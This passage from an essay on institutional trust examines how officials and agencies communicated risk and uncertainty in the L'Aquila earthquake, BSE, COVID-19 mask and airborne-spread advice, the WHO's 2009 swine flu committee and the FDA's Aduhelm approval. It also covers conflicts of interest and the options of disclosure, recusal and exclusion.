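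| Was the risk assessment adequate? | No, because it ignored weak buildings and where people lived | Yes, because the analysis of the tremors was scientifically correct |
| Who answered for what the public heard? | The scientists and the department, and the scientists should have corrected misleading statements | The department alone |

The appeal court also found no proof that the scientists knew of any plan to make a public statement. That finding is hard to reconcile with Stati's parting words or Barberi's presence at the press conference. According to trial evidence, Barberi and another of the scientists, Mauro Dolce, each rang Bertolaso that evening to say the meeting "went as instructed". Imperiale and Vanclay conclude that the meeting was a political stunt and accuse some of the scientists of sycophancy. The accusation seems fair for Barberi and Dolce, but Boschi and the others may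 not have known how the department meant to use them.

Warner Marzocchi, a scientist at Boschi's institute, told Physics World that scientists should provide the best information and leave others to decide what to do. The final verdict broadly adopted that division of labour. It is a sensible rule for deciding who goes to prison, but it does less for public trust, because the department had used the scientists' reputation and the public could not tell that the scientists had not approved the message. Bertolaso, who had arranged this, was acquitted in a separate trial in September 2016 (AGI, 2016).

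### Absence of evidence and the fear of panic

Ministers and officials in Britain and Italy treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. Finding nothing is informative only if you would probably have found something if the danger were real. The human forms of diseases like BSE can take many years to produce symptoms, so in 1989 there would have been few or no human cases to see even if BSE could infect people.

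Suppose someone in 1989 thought there was a 10% chance that BSE could infect people and, if it could, a 95% chance that nobody would be visibly ill yet. By Bayes' rule, the absence of human cases should have lowered their estimate only from 10% to about 9.5%. "There is no evidence" was therefore true, but it should have reassured almost nobody. The 200 years in which scrapie had caused no known human cases were much better evidence, but only about scrapie.

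De Bernardinis's mistake in L'Aquila was to say there was no danger when the scientists had said only that they could not tell whether a large earthquake was coming. They were right that small tremors do not reliably signal a large earthquake, since most swarms of small tremors end without one. But a large earthquake is still more likely during a swarm than in a quiet week, even if the chance on any given day stays low.

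In both cases, officials sincerely wanted to prevent panic. A scare over beef could ruin farmers who had done nothing wrong, and a mass evacuation can hurt people too. But officials also have a selfish reason to reassure. *The L'Aquila earthquake case is not "science on trial"* (Etienne and Palermo, 2012) argues that Italian officials have sometimes played down risks because they faced few consequences if they were wrong. Most tremors are not followed by a major earthquake, so these reassurances usually prove right, and officials keep giving them until a major earthquake does follow.

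Reassurance also deprived people of the chance to choose easy precautions. A family in L'Aquila could have slept in the car for a night or two, and a parent in Britain could have bought chicken instead of beef. They could have made these choices without a prediction if they had known that the experts were unsure. Officials assumed that admitting this uncertainty would cause alarm or reduce trust, and researchers have since tested that assumption in experiments.

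### The Food Standards Agency

Britain's main reform after BSE was to take food safety away from the ministry that looked after farmers. The Prime Minister, Tony Blair, said he was determined to "rebuild that trust", the phrase O'Neill objects to, but his government did create something people could check, the Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000 as a government department without a minister in charge. The agency explains that a board runs it, although ministers appoint the members.

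The Food Standards Agency's board decided to meet in public, starting with its first formal meeting that May, and to put agendas and notes online, according to a University of Reading account of the launch. The agency's *Our history* also cites its statutory objective to make its decisions, and the information behind them, accessible to the public. The agency can speak to the public directly, so its advice does not have to go through a minister's summary, as Southwood's did when Thompson answered Davies in April 1989.

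The agency also delivered bad news. In 2001–02 it investigated 506 incidents that might have affected food safety and issued 47 food hazard warnings, according to the National Audit Office (2003), which audits government spending.

The agency's first chairman, the zoologist Sir John Krebs, writes in *Establishing a single, independent food standards agency* that the agency increased public trust in food safety by being honest about risks and uncertainties and by making decisions openly. Survey results are consistent with his view. The National Audit Office reported that the share of the public who had heard of the agency rose from 58% in 2000 to 76% in 2002, and that 60% were very or fairly confident in its role. An agency official later told Canadian parliamentarians that awareness had reached about 80% and confidence 66%, and that confidence had risen steadily since the agency began, according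 to openparliament.ca. At the end of his term, Krebs cited a 2003 Norwegian study in which Britain had the highest public confidence in food safety of six European countries, but he still thought the agency had a long way to go.

This is decent evidence that trust recovered, but much weaker evidence of why. Most of it comes from the agency's own surveys or leaders. The agency did not exist before 2000, so its figures have no baseline from before the crisis, and confidence in a new agency differs from confidence in what a minister says about beef. The cattle epidemic was also shrinking fast by then, and trust might have risen under almost any arrangement once the bad news stopped. The reforms arrived together, so nobody can tell whether the public meetings, the independence from the farming ministry or the candour about uncertainty helped most. The Norwegian comparison is the hardest to dismiss,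 because its researchers had no stake in the agency and Britain, where BSE had done the most damage, might have been expected to come last.

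## What did the pandemic reversals on masks and airborne spread do to health agencies?

In the BSE and L'Aquila cases, officials dropped the scientists' caveats, but in the first months of COVID-19, health agencies often left the caveats out themselves. In February 2020 the US Surgeon General told Americans that masks would not protect them, and in March the World Health Organization (WHO) announced that the virus was not airborne. American officials reversed their advice within five weeks, while the WHO took almost 21 months to reverse its position.

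An agency may change its advice because it has learned something, without having done anything wrong. It may also have been too sure of itself at the start, or had a reason for its original advice that it didn't give. The public usually sees only the change. The reversals on masks and airborne spread both involved new evidence and overconfidence, and the mask advice also served a purpose that officials explained badly.

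### Masks in the United States

On 29 February 2020 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, who speaks for the federal government on public health, tweeted, "Seriously people — STOP BUYING MASKS!" He said masks were "NOT effective" in keeping the general public from catching the virus and warned of the risk if health workers could not get them. He later deleted the tweet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A timeline of the CDC's advice on face masks* (2021). In March he repeated on television that "masks do not work for the general public", The Washington Times (2020) reported. The CDC and the WHO gave milder advice that month, telling healthy people to leave masks to the sick and their carers.

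Masks were so scarce that some medical workers were making them out of plastic report covers, according to SouthGATV's *Top health officials have changed their minds about face masks*. At the end of March the CDC was considering changing its advice but feared a run on N95s, the close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles and that hospitals needed most, according to reports collected in KFF Health News' *CDC considers shifting guidance on masks*.

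On 3 April the CDC recommended that people wear cloth face coverings in public places where they could not keep their distance, after learning more about how easily people without symptoms spread the virus. A mask can protect other people as well as the wearer, so if people can be infectious without knowing it, everyone has a reason to wear one, not just those who are visibly ill. Adams's office gave roughly this explanation in a 9 April statement, which Michigan Public (2020) reported. The office said that in February he had followed the CDC and the WHO in advising against masks as protection for the wearer, and that the understanding of symptomless spread had since changed.

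This explanation is only partly right, because there were signs of symptomless infection well before April. By 20 February, about half the people who had tested positive on the *Diamond Princess*, a cruise ship quarantined in Japan, had no symptoms when tested. A positive test does not prove that someone is infectious, and some of those passengers fell ill later, so in February officials had much better reason to be unsure than to be certain.

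New evidence about who spreads the virus also can't justify the earlier claim that masks do not protect the wearer. Researchers had little good evidence either way on whether masks protected ordinary people in shops and on buses. Adams turned that into a claim that masks did not work. British ministers made the same mistake when they treated a lack of human BSE cases as evidence that beef was safe.

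Some critics think that officials knowingly lied about masks to save them for hospitals. The tweet counts against the strongest version of this claim, because Adams mentioned health workers' needs in it. But he did not explain why masks would be useless for the public and vital for nurses. He could have said that nurses spend hours close to infected patients and know how to fit an N95. In June 2020 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told the news site TheStreet that experts had been worried about the short supply of masks when they advised the public against wearing them. So the shortage seems to have influenced the advice more than the words "not effective" would suggest.

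Officials could have said that masks might help a little, but that hospitals needed them far more and people should therefore not buy them. Perhaps that message would have led more people to buy masks. But officials could also have recommended home-made cloth masks in February, which would have taken no supplies from hospitals. Adams and the CDC recommended them in April, with a video on making one from a T-shirt and rubber bands.

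### The WHO and airborne spread

People breathe out particles of many sizes. The largest fall to the ground within a metre or two, while the smallest, called aerosols, can hang in the air like smoke. Infection-control specialists traditionally called particles above five micrometres droplets, and reserved the word "airborne" for diseases such as measles that clearly spread through aerosols. The distinction matters because keeping a distance works well against droplets, but aerosols can build up in a stuffy room. People then also need ventilation, and health workers may need an N95 instead of a loose surgical mask.

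The WHO changed its position in stages.

| Date | The WHO's position |
|---|---|
| 28 March 2020 | "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne" |
| July 2020 | Nobody can rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms |
| April 2021 | People can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, mainly at short range |
| 23 December 2021 | The virus is airborne at short range, and at long range in some indoor settings |
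| April 2024 | New terms for every disease that spreads through the air |

Some of the evidence arrived after the first statement. On 10 March 2020, a choir in Washington State rehearsed for two and a half hours with one infected singer, and as many as 52 of the other 60 people caught the virus. Public health officials published their investigation in May. Aerosols are the obvious explanation, although the singers also shared snacks and stacked chairs together. In July, 239 scientists supported an open letter asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread, and the WHO made its first concession within days.

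The WHO then took another 17 months to use the word "airborne" plainly. In a *Nature* feature, *Why the WHO took two years to say COVID is airborne*, Lewis (2022) describes how the WHO "quietly edited" a web page on 23 December 2021. The new text said that people could catch the virus by inhaling particles at short range, and that aerosols could travel further in crowded or poorly ventilated rooms. Jose-Luis Jimenez, an aerosol chemist, told Lewis that it was a relief to see the WHO finally use the word.

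Part of the dispute was about vocabulary. A specialist who reserved "airborne" for diseases like measles could have thought the March 2020 tweet was defensible, but most people would have taken it to mean that they could not catch the virus from the air in a room. The WHO's 2024 terminology drops the five-micrometre line and calls everything an infected person breathes out "infectious respiratory particles", whatever their size. Diseases spread "through the air" when people inhale these particles, which counts as airborne transmission, or when the particles land directly on the mouth, nose or eyes. The new terms should make the misunderstanding less likely to recur, but agreeing on them took four years, and they do not settle which precautions a hospital should take.

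The WHO demanded strong evidence before it would say that the virus was airborne, but much less before it announced in capital letters that the virus was not. The epidemiologist May Chu argues that the WHO tends to be conservative to avoid putting out information that later proves incorrect, according to CU Anschutz's *Why the WHO Took Two Years to Say COVID is Airborne* (2022). That caution is the WHO's best defence, but it only justified saying "we don't know yet".

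Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told Lewis that he saw "two failures, not one" at the WHO. He thought it had been reluctant to change its mind and then reluctant to tell people that it had. He attributed this to a fear, common among scientific organisations, of losing credibility by admitting a mistake. The edit of 23 December 2021 fits his description well, because anyone who had believed the tweet would have had to reread an explanatory web page to find out that it was wrong.

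*How Covid-19 spreads*, by Greenhalgh and several colleagues, argues that inaccurate early accounts of how the virus spread led to a flawed policy response, with tragic consequences. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has since reached a similar view about hospitals in *We coped, but only just* (2026). Its chair, the former judge Baroness Hallett, found that the first infection-control guidance was flawed because it assumed that the virus spread by contact and did not properly consider aerosols.

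In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Impact of Covid-19 pandemic on healthcare systems*, Hallett recommends that future guidance allow for every plausible route of transmission until there is enough evidence to rule it out, and that it explain the reasons for each precaution. She also wants experts in viral transmission to help write the guidance alongside clinicians. In effect, the recommendation reverses the burden of proof the WHO had used.

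But knowing how a virus spreads does not settle which mask a nurse should wear. Susan Hopkins, who was the chief Covid adviser at Public Health England, told the inquiry that FFP3 masks, a European grade that filters out more particles than the N95, protected people well in the laboratory. But she considered the evidence that they worked better than surgical masks on hospital wards "weak", and some staff who wore them for long periods got facial ulcers or had trouble breathing (BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told*). Under Hallett's rule, an agency could still decide that surgical masks were the better choice, but it would have to say that the virus might be airborne and explain why it chose them anyway, so that people did not mistake a judgment about masks for a fact about the virus.

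### The CDC's faulty tests and the school guidance

The CDC also lost credibility for reasons that had little to do with changing science. In early February 2020 it sent state laboratories a test for the virus, and many found that it gave false or unusable results. The country went for weeks with very little testing while the virus spread.

Investigators never fully established what had gone wrong with the CDC's test kits. A 2023 audit by HHS OIG, the health department's watchdog, found weaknesses in how the CDC developed the kits and controlled quality in its laboratories. Auditors could not rule out contamination. Dark Daily reported that they also found laboratories using two incompatible document systems, so staff could not tell current procedures from drafts or obsolete versions. An earlier summary by the department's lawyers had criticised the small laboratory that designed the test,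 but BuzzFeed News found documents and witnesses suggesting that a larger CDC laboratory may have been responsible.

This was a failure of ability, in Mayer and colleagues' terms, and better communication would not have fixed it. It is also the pandemic failure closest to the work of an AI safety institute, because the CDC had sent out a faulty measuring tool. The state laboratories noticed within days because they ran the test on samples they knew contained no virus. AI evaluations often lack such an easy check.

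The dispute over schools was about the CDC's integrity. Its new director, Rochelle Walensky, had promised in January 2021 that the agency's guidance would be free from politics. On 12 February, the agency published a plan for reopening schools in phases, depending on how widely the virus was spreading. Critics called the standards unreasonably strict, while the two largest teachers' unions, which had been hesitant about reopening, welcomed the plan (Undark's *A Teachers Union Shaped CDC School Guidance. Is That a Problem?* (2021)).

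In May, the *New York Post* published emails showing that one of those unions, the American Federation of Teachers, had suggested changes to a draft. A conservative watchdog group had obtained the emails under freedom of information law. According to National Review, the CDC had adopted at least two of the suggestions in some form. One was a warning that the agency might have to update the guidance if a new variant caused high transmission, and the other concerned concessions for teachers at high medical risk. Fox News' *Teachers unions influenced last-minute CDC school guidance* later reported that both unions had received the document before the public did.

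The CDC said in its defence that it routinely consults organisations affected by its guidance, partly to check that people can follow it. That is reasonable, since teachers know things about classrooms that epidemiologists don't. The Delta variant also showed that summer that the warning about variants was correct. The union did not control the agency. In March 2021 the CDC relaxed its rule of six feet between pupils even though the union's president, Randi Weingarten, raised concerns about the change (Education Week, *Teachers' Union Leader Raises Concerns About CDC's Eased Distancing Guidelines for Schools*, 2021). In a later letter to Congress, the American Federation of Teachers (2023) pointed out that the CDC only advises schools and has no power to open or close them.

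Senator Richard Burr told Walensky at a hearing that the emails suggested some people had "preferred access" to the wording, according to Education Week (2021). That was a better argument than the claim that the union had dictated the guidance. The union was an important ally of President Biden, and its members had an obvious stake in the outcome. If the CDC had published the unions' comments, along with everyone else's, when it released the guidance, readers could have judged whether two modest edits mattered. Instead, they learned about the edits from the agency's opponents nearly three months later.

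### What the reviews found

Walensky ordered a review of the CDC in April 2022. James Macrae, an official from another part of the health department, interviewed about 120 CDC employees, as well as outsiders. In August, Walensky told staff that the CDC was responsible for "some pretty dramatic, pretty public mistakes, from testing to data to communications", according to *CDC struggles to regain public health footing*. The CDC (2022) repeated the admission in slightly softer words in a written summary on 1 September.

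This was an unusually frank statement from a serving agency head. Richard Besser, a former acting director, welcomed the admission and the accompanying plan, Good Morning America reported. But the CDC initially released only some of Macrae's main findings and recommendations, and Macrae worked for the CDC's parent department. The Day's *CDC, under fire, lays out plan to become more nimble and accountable* describes remedies that included releasing scientific findings faster, writing clearer guidance, and rewarding staff for action over publications. Those changes would have helped with many of the agency's problems, but not much with masks in February 2020, when the official advice was already quick and very clear.

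The British inquiry paid more attention to how certain the advisers had been. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on political decisions during the pandemic, Hallett (2025) examined the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), the panel that gave ministers most of their scientific advice. SAGE produced an agreed statement after each meeting but only occasionally said how confident it was in its conclusions. Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer and co-chair of the group, told her that SAGE should have used labels such as "high confidence" and "low confidence" from the beginning.

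The agreed statements also left out minority opinions. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who sat on one of SAGE's subgroups, thought this gave ministers too narrow a set of options. Sir Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, defended the practice. He said a prime minister given several conflicting opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up relying on a single person. Hallett largely agreed with Van-Tam and concluded that SAGE's approach had worked on balance, but she recommended that future minutes state the group's confidence and explain the uncertainties and their sources.

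Labels help only if the people who pass on the advice keep them. In autumn 2020 SAGE's modellers drafted worst-case scenarios, which showed what could realistically happen if the government did nothing. Ministers used them in public to help justify a second lockdown. Newspapers and politicians then criticised the modellers when the scenarios did not come true, although the modellers had never meant them as predictions. Boschi took similar blame in L'Aquila for a claim he had not made.

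Ministers also said they were "following the science" so often that people could think SAGE was making the decisions. Hallett found this misleading, partly because the government was much less open about the economic and social advice it received. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reproduces a passage in which she says she thought it may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered. But Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, admitted that the experts had been "wrong" to think they could control the first wave precisely with measures short of a lockdown, according to BBC News.

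Some of the false reassurance came from ministers alone. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, claimed to have thrown a "protective ring" around care homes, but the Covid inquiry reported in October 2026 that this claim was unfounded (Marsden, 2026, *What we learned from Covid Inquiry report on social care*).

### Did the reversals themselves lower trust?

Polls provide surprisingly little evidence that the reversals immediately reduced public trust. The Pew Research Center recorded its highest level of confidence in scientists in the second half of April 2020, about three weeks after the CDC reversed its mask advice. The share of Democrats with a great deal of confidence was even higher that November. But Pew had no survey from just before the change, so a rise in support for scientists early in the pandemic may have hidden a loss.

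The WHO's reversal is even harder to link to a change in trust. It happened in small steps over many months, and most people probably never heard about the edited web page. During the same period, the CDC came under political pressure and banned evictions, and health experts supported mass protests in a letter, so a fall in trust between one poll and the next could have many causes.

The early mask advice may have done more damage later, when other people cited it. By May 2020, Adams's early remarks were going viral again, weeks after he had changed his mind. Ohio state representative Nino Vitale was among those sharing them (Snopes' *Did the US Surgeon General Recommend the Public Not Wear Masks?* (2020)). In a television interview that July, President Trump explained why he would not consider a national mask mandate. KSL NewsRadio reported him saying that "Dr. Fauci said don't wear a mask"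 and then "all of a sudden" everybody had to wear one.

A delayed effect like this would fit the polls better, because it would build up slowly and mainly affect people who listened to those politicians. Republicans did account for nearly all of the later fall in confidence. But politicians who wanted to attack health officials had plenty of other material, and nobody knows how much the old clips helped them.

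The reversals probably reduced trust in the agencies somewhat, mostly because the original statements had been so absolute. If Adams had said in February that the evidence on masks was thin and the advice might change, his statement would have been much less useful to his critics. This is a judgment about what is plausible, since no survey followed the same people before and after the mask reversal and compared them with people who had not heard about it.

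Denmark shows that a health agency can change its advice on masks and keep the public's trust. In spring 2020, Danish authorities saw no need for healthy people to wear masks, but the government required them on public transport in August and in shops in October. In April and May 2020, Danish researchers ran a trial with about 6,000 people, randomly choosing which of them would be advised to wear surgical masks outside the home. In the mask group, 1.8% caught the virus, compared with 2.1% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial measured protection for the wearer, not for other people. Political scientist Michael Bang Petersen and his team at Aarhus University surveyed Danes throughout the pandemic and found that they had high trust in their health authorities.

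The comparison with Denmark doesn't show that Danish officials handled uncertainty better, because Denmark differed from the United States in too many other ways. Before the pandemic, about three quarters of Danes said that most people can be trusted, compared with well under half of Americans. The Danish parliament passed its first emergency law unanimously, so few Danes heard their own party's leaders attack the health authorities in the early months. A much smaller share of the population also died. People also pick Denmark as an example because trust held up there, so it can't show how many equally candid agencies lost trust. A fairer test would first examine how agencies in many countries explained their reversals, and only then look at what happened to trust.

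## What happens when industry ties or secret membership come to light?

In June 2009, the WHO declared a swine flu pandemic on the advice of a committee whose members it would not name. A year later, journalists showed that several of the WHO's flu advisers had also worked for companies that made flu drugs and vaccines. An inquiry with access to the WHO's internal papers then found no sign that the companies had influenced its decisions, but by that time the secrecy itself had damaged public trust.

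### The WHO's swine flu committee

A new influenza virus, H1N1, appeared in the spring of 2009. Margaret Chan, the WHO's director-general, convened an emergency committee in April and declared a pandemic on 11 June. The declaration activated dormant contracts for pandemic vaccines, according to *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. The committee's advice was therefore worth a great deal to manufacturers, but the public knew the name of only one member, its chair, the Australian professor John Mackenzie.

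The WHO said that secrecy protected the members from outside influence. Mackenzie argued that nobody could have approached the other members because nobody knew who they were (IP-Watch's *Committee Examines Undue Influence, Coordination In WHO Avian Flu Response* (2010)). That is a reasonable argument about new lobbying, but it doesn't address ties that members already have. The WHO also applied it inconsistently, since it published the membership of its standing vaccine group. The secrecy moved suspicion onto the advisers whose names were public. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine group, told Cohen and Carter that journalists had abused his members over decisions they had no part in.

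The most damaging discovery in the *BMJ* article concerned guidance on antiviral drugs that the WHO published in 2004. It told countries planning to use the drugs in a pandemic to stockpile them in advance. Its author, Fred Hayden, confirmed that Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consultancy at the time. The experts who wrote two other parts of the guidance also had industry ties. Both had declared their ties in journals, and Hayden said that experts had filled in declaration forms for the WHO meeting behind the guidance. But the WHO printed none of this with the guidance, and Chan's office refused to release the forms.

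The article did not show that the ties had changed the advice, as Medical Xpress (2010) pointed out. Politicians were less careful. Paul Flynn, a British MP investigating for the Council of Europe, called swine flu "a pandemic that never really was" when he presented his findings alongside the *BMJ*'s editor (Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*). Later that month the council's parliamentary assembly backed his call for more transparency with 60 of the 62 votes cast, according to IP-Watch's *WHO Flu Misconduct Debate Polarising As Independent Review Advances* (2010). The assembly's resolution, *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (2010), warned that the lack of transparency would reduce confidence in public health advice and could prove disastrous in a worse pandemic, but it gave no figures to show whether confidence had changed.

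The WHO published the names of its H1N1 emergency committee's members in August 2010, when it declared the pandemic over. The 16 experts, whom it had always planned to name then, included five with past or present ties to drug companies (Sukkar (2010), in *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*). The ties listed in the WHO's *H1N1 IHR Emergency Committee* were fairly modest. Arnold Monto, an American epidemiologist, had consulted for five companies, for less than $10,000 each. The heads of influenza work at the CDC and at its British counterpart ran laboratories that received industry money. The WHO judged that none of these interests required excluding anyone.

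### What the Fineberg review found

Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, led the WHO's official review. The review committee's report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011), rejected the main accusation. The committee interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives, read internal documents, and found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced or tried to influence the WHO's decisions. It also found that the WHO had delayed declaring a pandemic until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions, which is hard to reconcile with a rush to enrich vaccine makers.

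Fineberg's committee was much more critical of how the WHO had handled suspicion. It called the secrecy an understandable attempt to protect members, but said it "paradoxically fed suspicions that the Organization had something to hide". It also judged that the procedures for managing conflicts of interest were not robust, systematic or open enough. Critics had accused the WHO in July 2009 of helping drug companies, and the WHO took almost five months to reply.

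In May 2009, weeks before declaring a pandemic, the WHO had also removed from its website, without telling anyone, a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". Critics concluded that it had loosened its definition so that it could declare one. Fineberg's committee accepted that staff were correcting an imprecise description, because the official definition had depended only on how far a virus spread. But it thought the WHO had invited the accusation by not explaining the change. The WHO made another unannounced edit, about airborne COVID-19, in December 2021, which suggests that it had not fully learned to explain such changes.

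The finding of no influence is only partly reassuring. Fineberg's committee had good access, so it would probably have found traces of a bribe or of pressure from a company, but a subtler influence would be much harder to find. A scientist who has spent years working with a drug's maker may sincerely think too well of the drug, and no internal memo would record that. The review's own independence was also open to question at first. According to Cohen and Carter, 13 of its 29 members belonged to the roster of experts from which the WHO had drawn the emergency committee. Mackenzie was also one of the reviewers, but he and Anthony Evans, another emergency committee member, resigned before the review finished.

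The finding is most convincing for the 2009 declaration, because the virus had plainly met the official criteria. It is less convincing for the 2004 stockpiling guidance, whose author was taking money from a company that stood to gain from his advice.

### SAGE in spring 2020

Secrecy can cause trouble even without industry ties. In the first months of COVID-19, the British government would not say who sat on SAGE. Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, told a parliamentary committee that secrecy protected members' security and shielded them from lobbying. The WHO had given much the same reason in 2009.

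In April 2020 *The Guardian* reported that Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's chief political adviser, had been attending SAGE meetings. Downing Street said he was not a member and went to listen and ask occasional questions. That may have been true, but ministers were telling the public they were following the science, and outsiders could not check whether a political adviser had helped shape SAGE's advice. The government published most of the participants' names on 4 May. The same day, Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser, held the first meeting of a rival group, Independent SAGE, and broadcast it online.

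Most people on the list were the academics and government scientists anyone would have expected. Publishing it in February would have had little downside for the government, apart from the real risk of harassment. Even in May, two members were able to keep their names off the list.

### Aduhelm

In the WHO and SAGE cases, the problem was who the advisers were. With Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, the advisers worked in public and the problem was the agency they advised. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, had worked so closely with the manufacturer, Biogen, that outsiders doubted the agency's judgment.

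Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm in March 2019, after an independent committee concluded that they were unlikely to succeed. When the company reanalysed the data, one trial seemed to show that the drug slowed patients' decline, while the other did not. The FDA agreed that June to analyse the data jointly with Biogen. Over the next year the two had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, according to *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), the report of an 18-month investigation by staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce. The FDA had no complete record of these contacts. Its files listed 13 meetings with Biogen, but the congressional investigators found at least 40 (Becker's Hospital Review's *Watchdog flags flaws in FDA's fast-track drug approvals*).

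The FDA's own statisticians were sceptical, and one concluded in September 2019 that the data did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. From about October, after raising concerns, the statisticians were no longer invited to the working group.

On 6 November 2020 the FDA put the evidence to an advisory committee of outside experts. The agency and a manufacturer normally write separate briefing papers for such a meeting, but the FDA and Biogen wrote this one together. The FDA drafted one paragraph, then asked Biogen to move it into the company's section. The statisticians saw the draft only two or three days before their comments were due. The briefing leaned towards approval, but none of the committee's 11 members recommended it.

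The FDA usually follows its committees' advice but does not have to, and it approved Aduhelm on 7 June 2021. In *FDA’s Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer’s Disease*, published that day, Patrizia Cavazzoni, the head of its drug centre, accepted that the trials left doubt about whether patients benefited. But every trial that measured amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, found that the drug reduced them. The FDA considered this "reasonably likely" to help patients, which is the legal test for *accelerated approval*, a route for serious diseases that lack good treatments. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's, and no new kind of drug for it had appeared since 2003. Biogen would have to run another trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if that trial failed.

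The advisers had considered whether the trials showed a benefit to patients, but the FDA approved the drug on a different and weaker standard that it never asked them about. On this account, it had not exactly overruled them. The House committees found that the FDA had considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months and switched routes within three weeks, after an internal expert council reacted badly in April 2021. The FDA could have reconvened the advisory committee to ask whether removing plaques was likely to help. Three committee members resigned within weeks of the approval. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history".

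Several large medical centres and the Department of Veterans Affairs then declined to offer Aduhelm, and in April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. The drug earned $3 million in 2021, though Biogen had hoped for as much as $18 billion a year at peak sales. Distrust of the FDA was only part of the reason. The drug also had known safety risks and at first cost $56,000 a year.

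Biogen gave up Aduhelm in January 2024 and ended the trial meant to settle whether it worked, saying the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy (Biogen, 2024). Evidence from similar drugs is mixed. Lecanemab, which Biogen developed with the Japanese company Eisai, also clears amyloid plaques and slowed decline in a trial of 1,795 people, but Roche's gantenerumab failed in two trials. So the FDA may have been right about plaques. But it had spent a year helping to assemble the evidence, which made it very hard for anyone to tell whether its view came from judging that evidence or from its part in assembling it.

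No investigator reported that Biogen had paid FDA staff. The FDA finished an internal review a week before the approval. It concluded that the early contacts with Biogen were appropriate given the need for treatments, but that the joint briefing paper was a mistake when FDA staff disagreed so strongly.

Aduhelm also seems to have been unusual. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 accelerated approvals and found similar problems in only three, including Aduhelm, even though investigators had picked ten of the 24 because interviewees had concerns about them. By May 2026 the FDA had carried out one of OIG's two recommendations, on keeping meeting records, but not the other, on when a new internal council must review an application (HHS OIG).

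### How much does industry money reduce credibility?

Experiments can isolate the effect of an industry tie from the other events in these cases. *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which participants judged a proposed study of the health risks of genetically modified food or trans fats. The researchers randomly varied who would carry out the study, across all 15 possible combinations of a university, a government agency, a non-governmental organisation and a large food company. When the company took part, 77% of participants had something negative to say about the partnership, compared with 28% when it did not. Seven of the eight combinations with the company also included at least one other partner, so adding a university or a government agency did not remove the suspicion.

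Doctors react similarly. Kesselheim, who later resigned over Aduhelm, led *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), in which 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that doctors would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary listed a drug company as the funder as when it listed the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency. Doctors discounted rigorous industry-funded trials about as much as poor ones.

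Readers have reason to trust company-sponsored studies somewhat less. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) pooled earlier comparisons and found that these studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. But a reader who discounts good and bad studies equally is judging them only by who funded them.

Disclosure can also affect the adviser. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins, with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When the volunteers knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the exaggeration.

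All three experiments used invented situations and low stakes. Participants also learned about the ties at the start, whereas the WHO's critics learned about its ties from journalists. People plausibly react worse to a tie that somebody else uncovers, but the evidence for this comes from cases like the WHO's rather than from these experiments.

### Disclosure, recusal or exclusion

The simplest way to avoid these problems would be to appoint only experts without industry ties, but there may not be enough of them. Companies pay for much of the research on influenza drugs and vaccines, so the people who know most about these products have often worked with their makers. The same is true in other fields with few specialists and rich companies, including advanced AI testing.

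Public disclosure lets an advisory body keep all its experts while outsiders judge their ties, which is why Hayden supported it. Disclosure is the least a body can do, and it would have spared the WHO much of its trouble in 2010. But an ordinary reader cannot know how much to discount advice from someone who once earned $7,000 from a drug company. Fineberg told Cohen and Carter that disclosure may be enough for a journal article, but that for expert judgment meant to influence policy "revealing is not enough".

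Recusal means advisers stand aside from the questions their ties affect. Monto could have advised on how the virus was spreading and left the room for any discussion of antivirals. But this works only if the questions can be separated. The emergency committee was not responsible for deciding whether companies should make a vaccine, yet its advice on declaring a pandemic set off the vaccine contracts. An adviser who stood aside from that advice would have had little left to do. Barbara Mintzes, a Canadian drug policy researcher, thought that tying the contracts to the declaration was itself a problem. If governments had written contracts that did not depend on the WHO's declaration, the advisers' ties would have mattered less.

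Excluding experts with conflicts of interest is the most convincing answer to suspicion, but it also sacrifices the most expertise. The Council of Europe's assembly wanted to keep everyone with a conflict out of sensitive decisions. If industry funding for an expert's laboratory counted as a conflict, that rule would have removed the heads of influenza work at both the American and British health agencies from the emergency committee in the middle of an outbreak. Karl Nicholson, one of the experts behind the 2004 guidance, objected that exclusion could deprive the WHO of important new information. To avoid this, Mintzes suggested consulting experts with industry ties but keeping them off the committee that decides.

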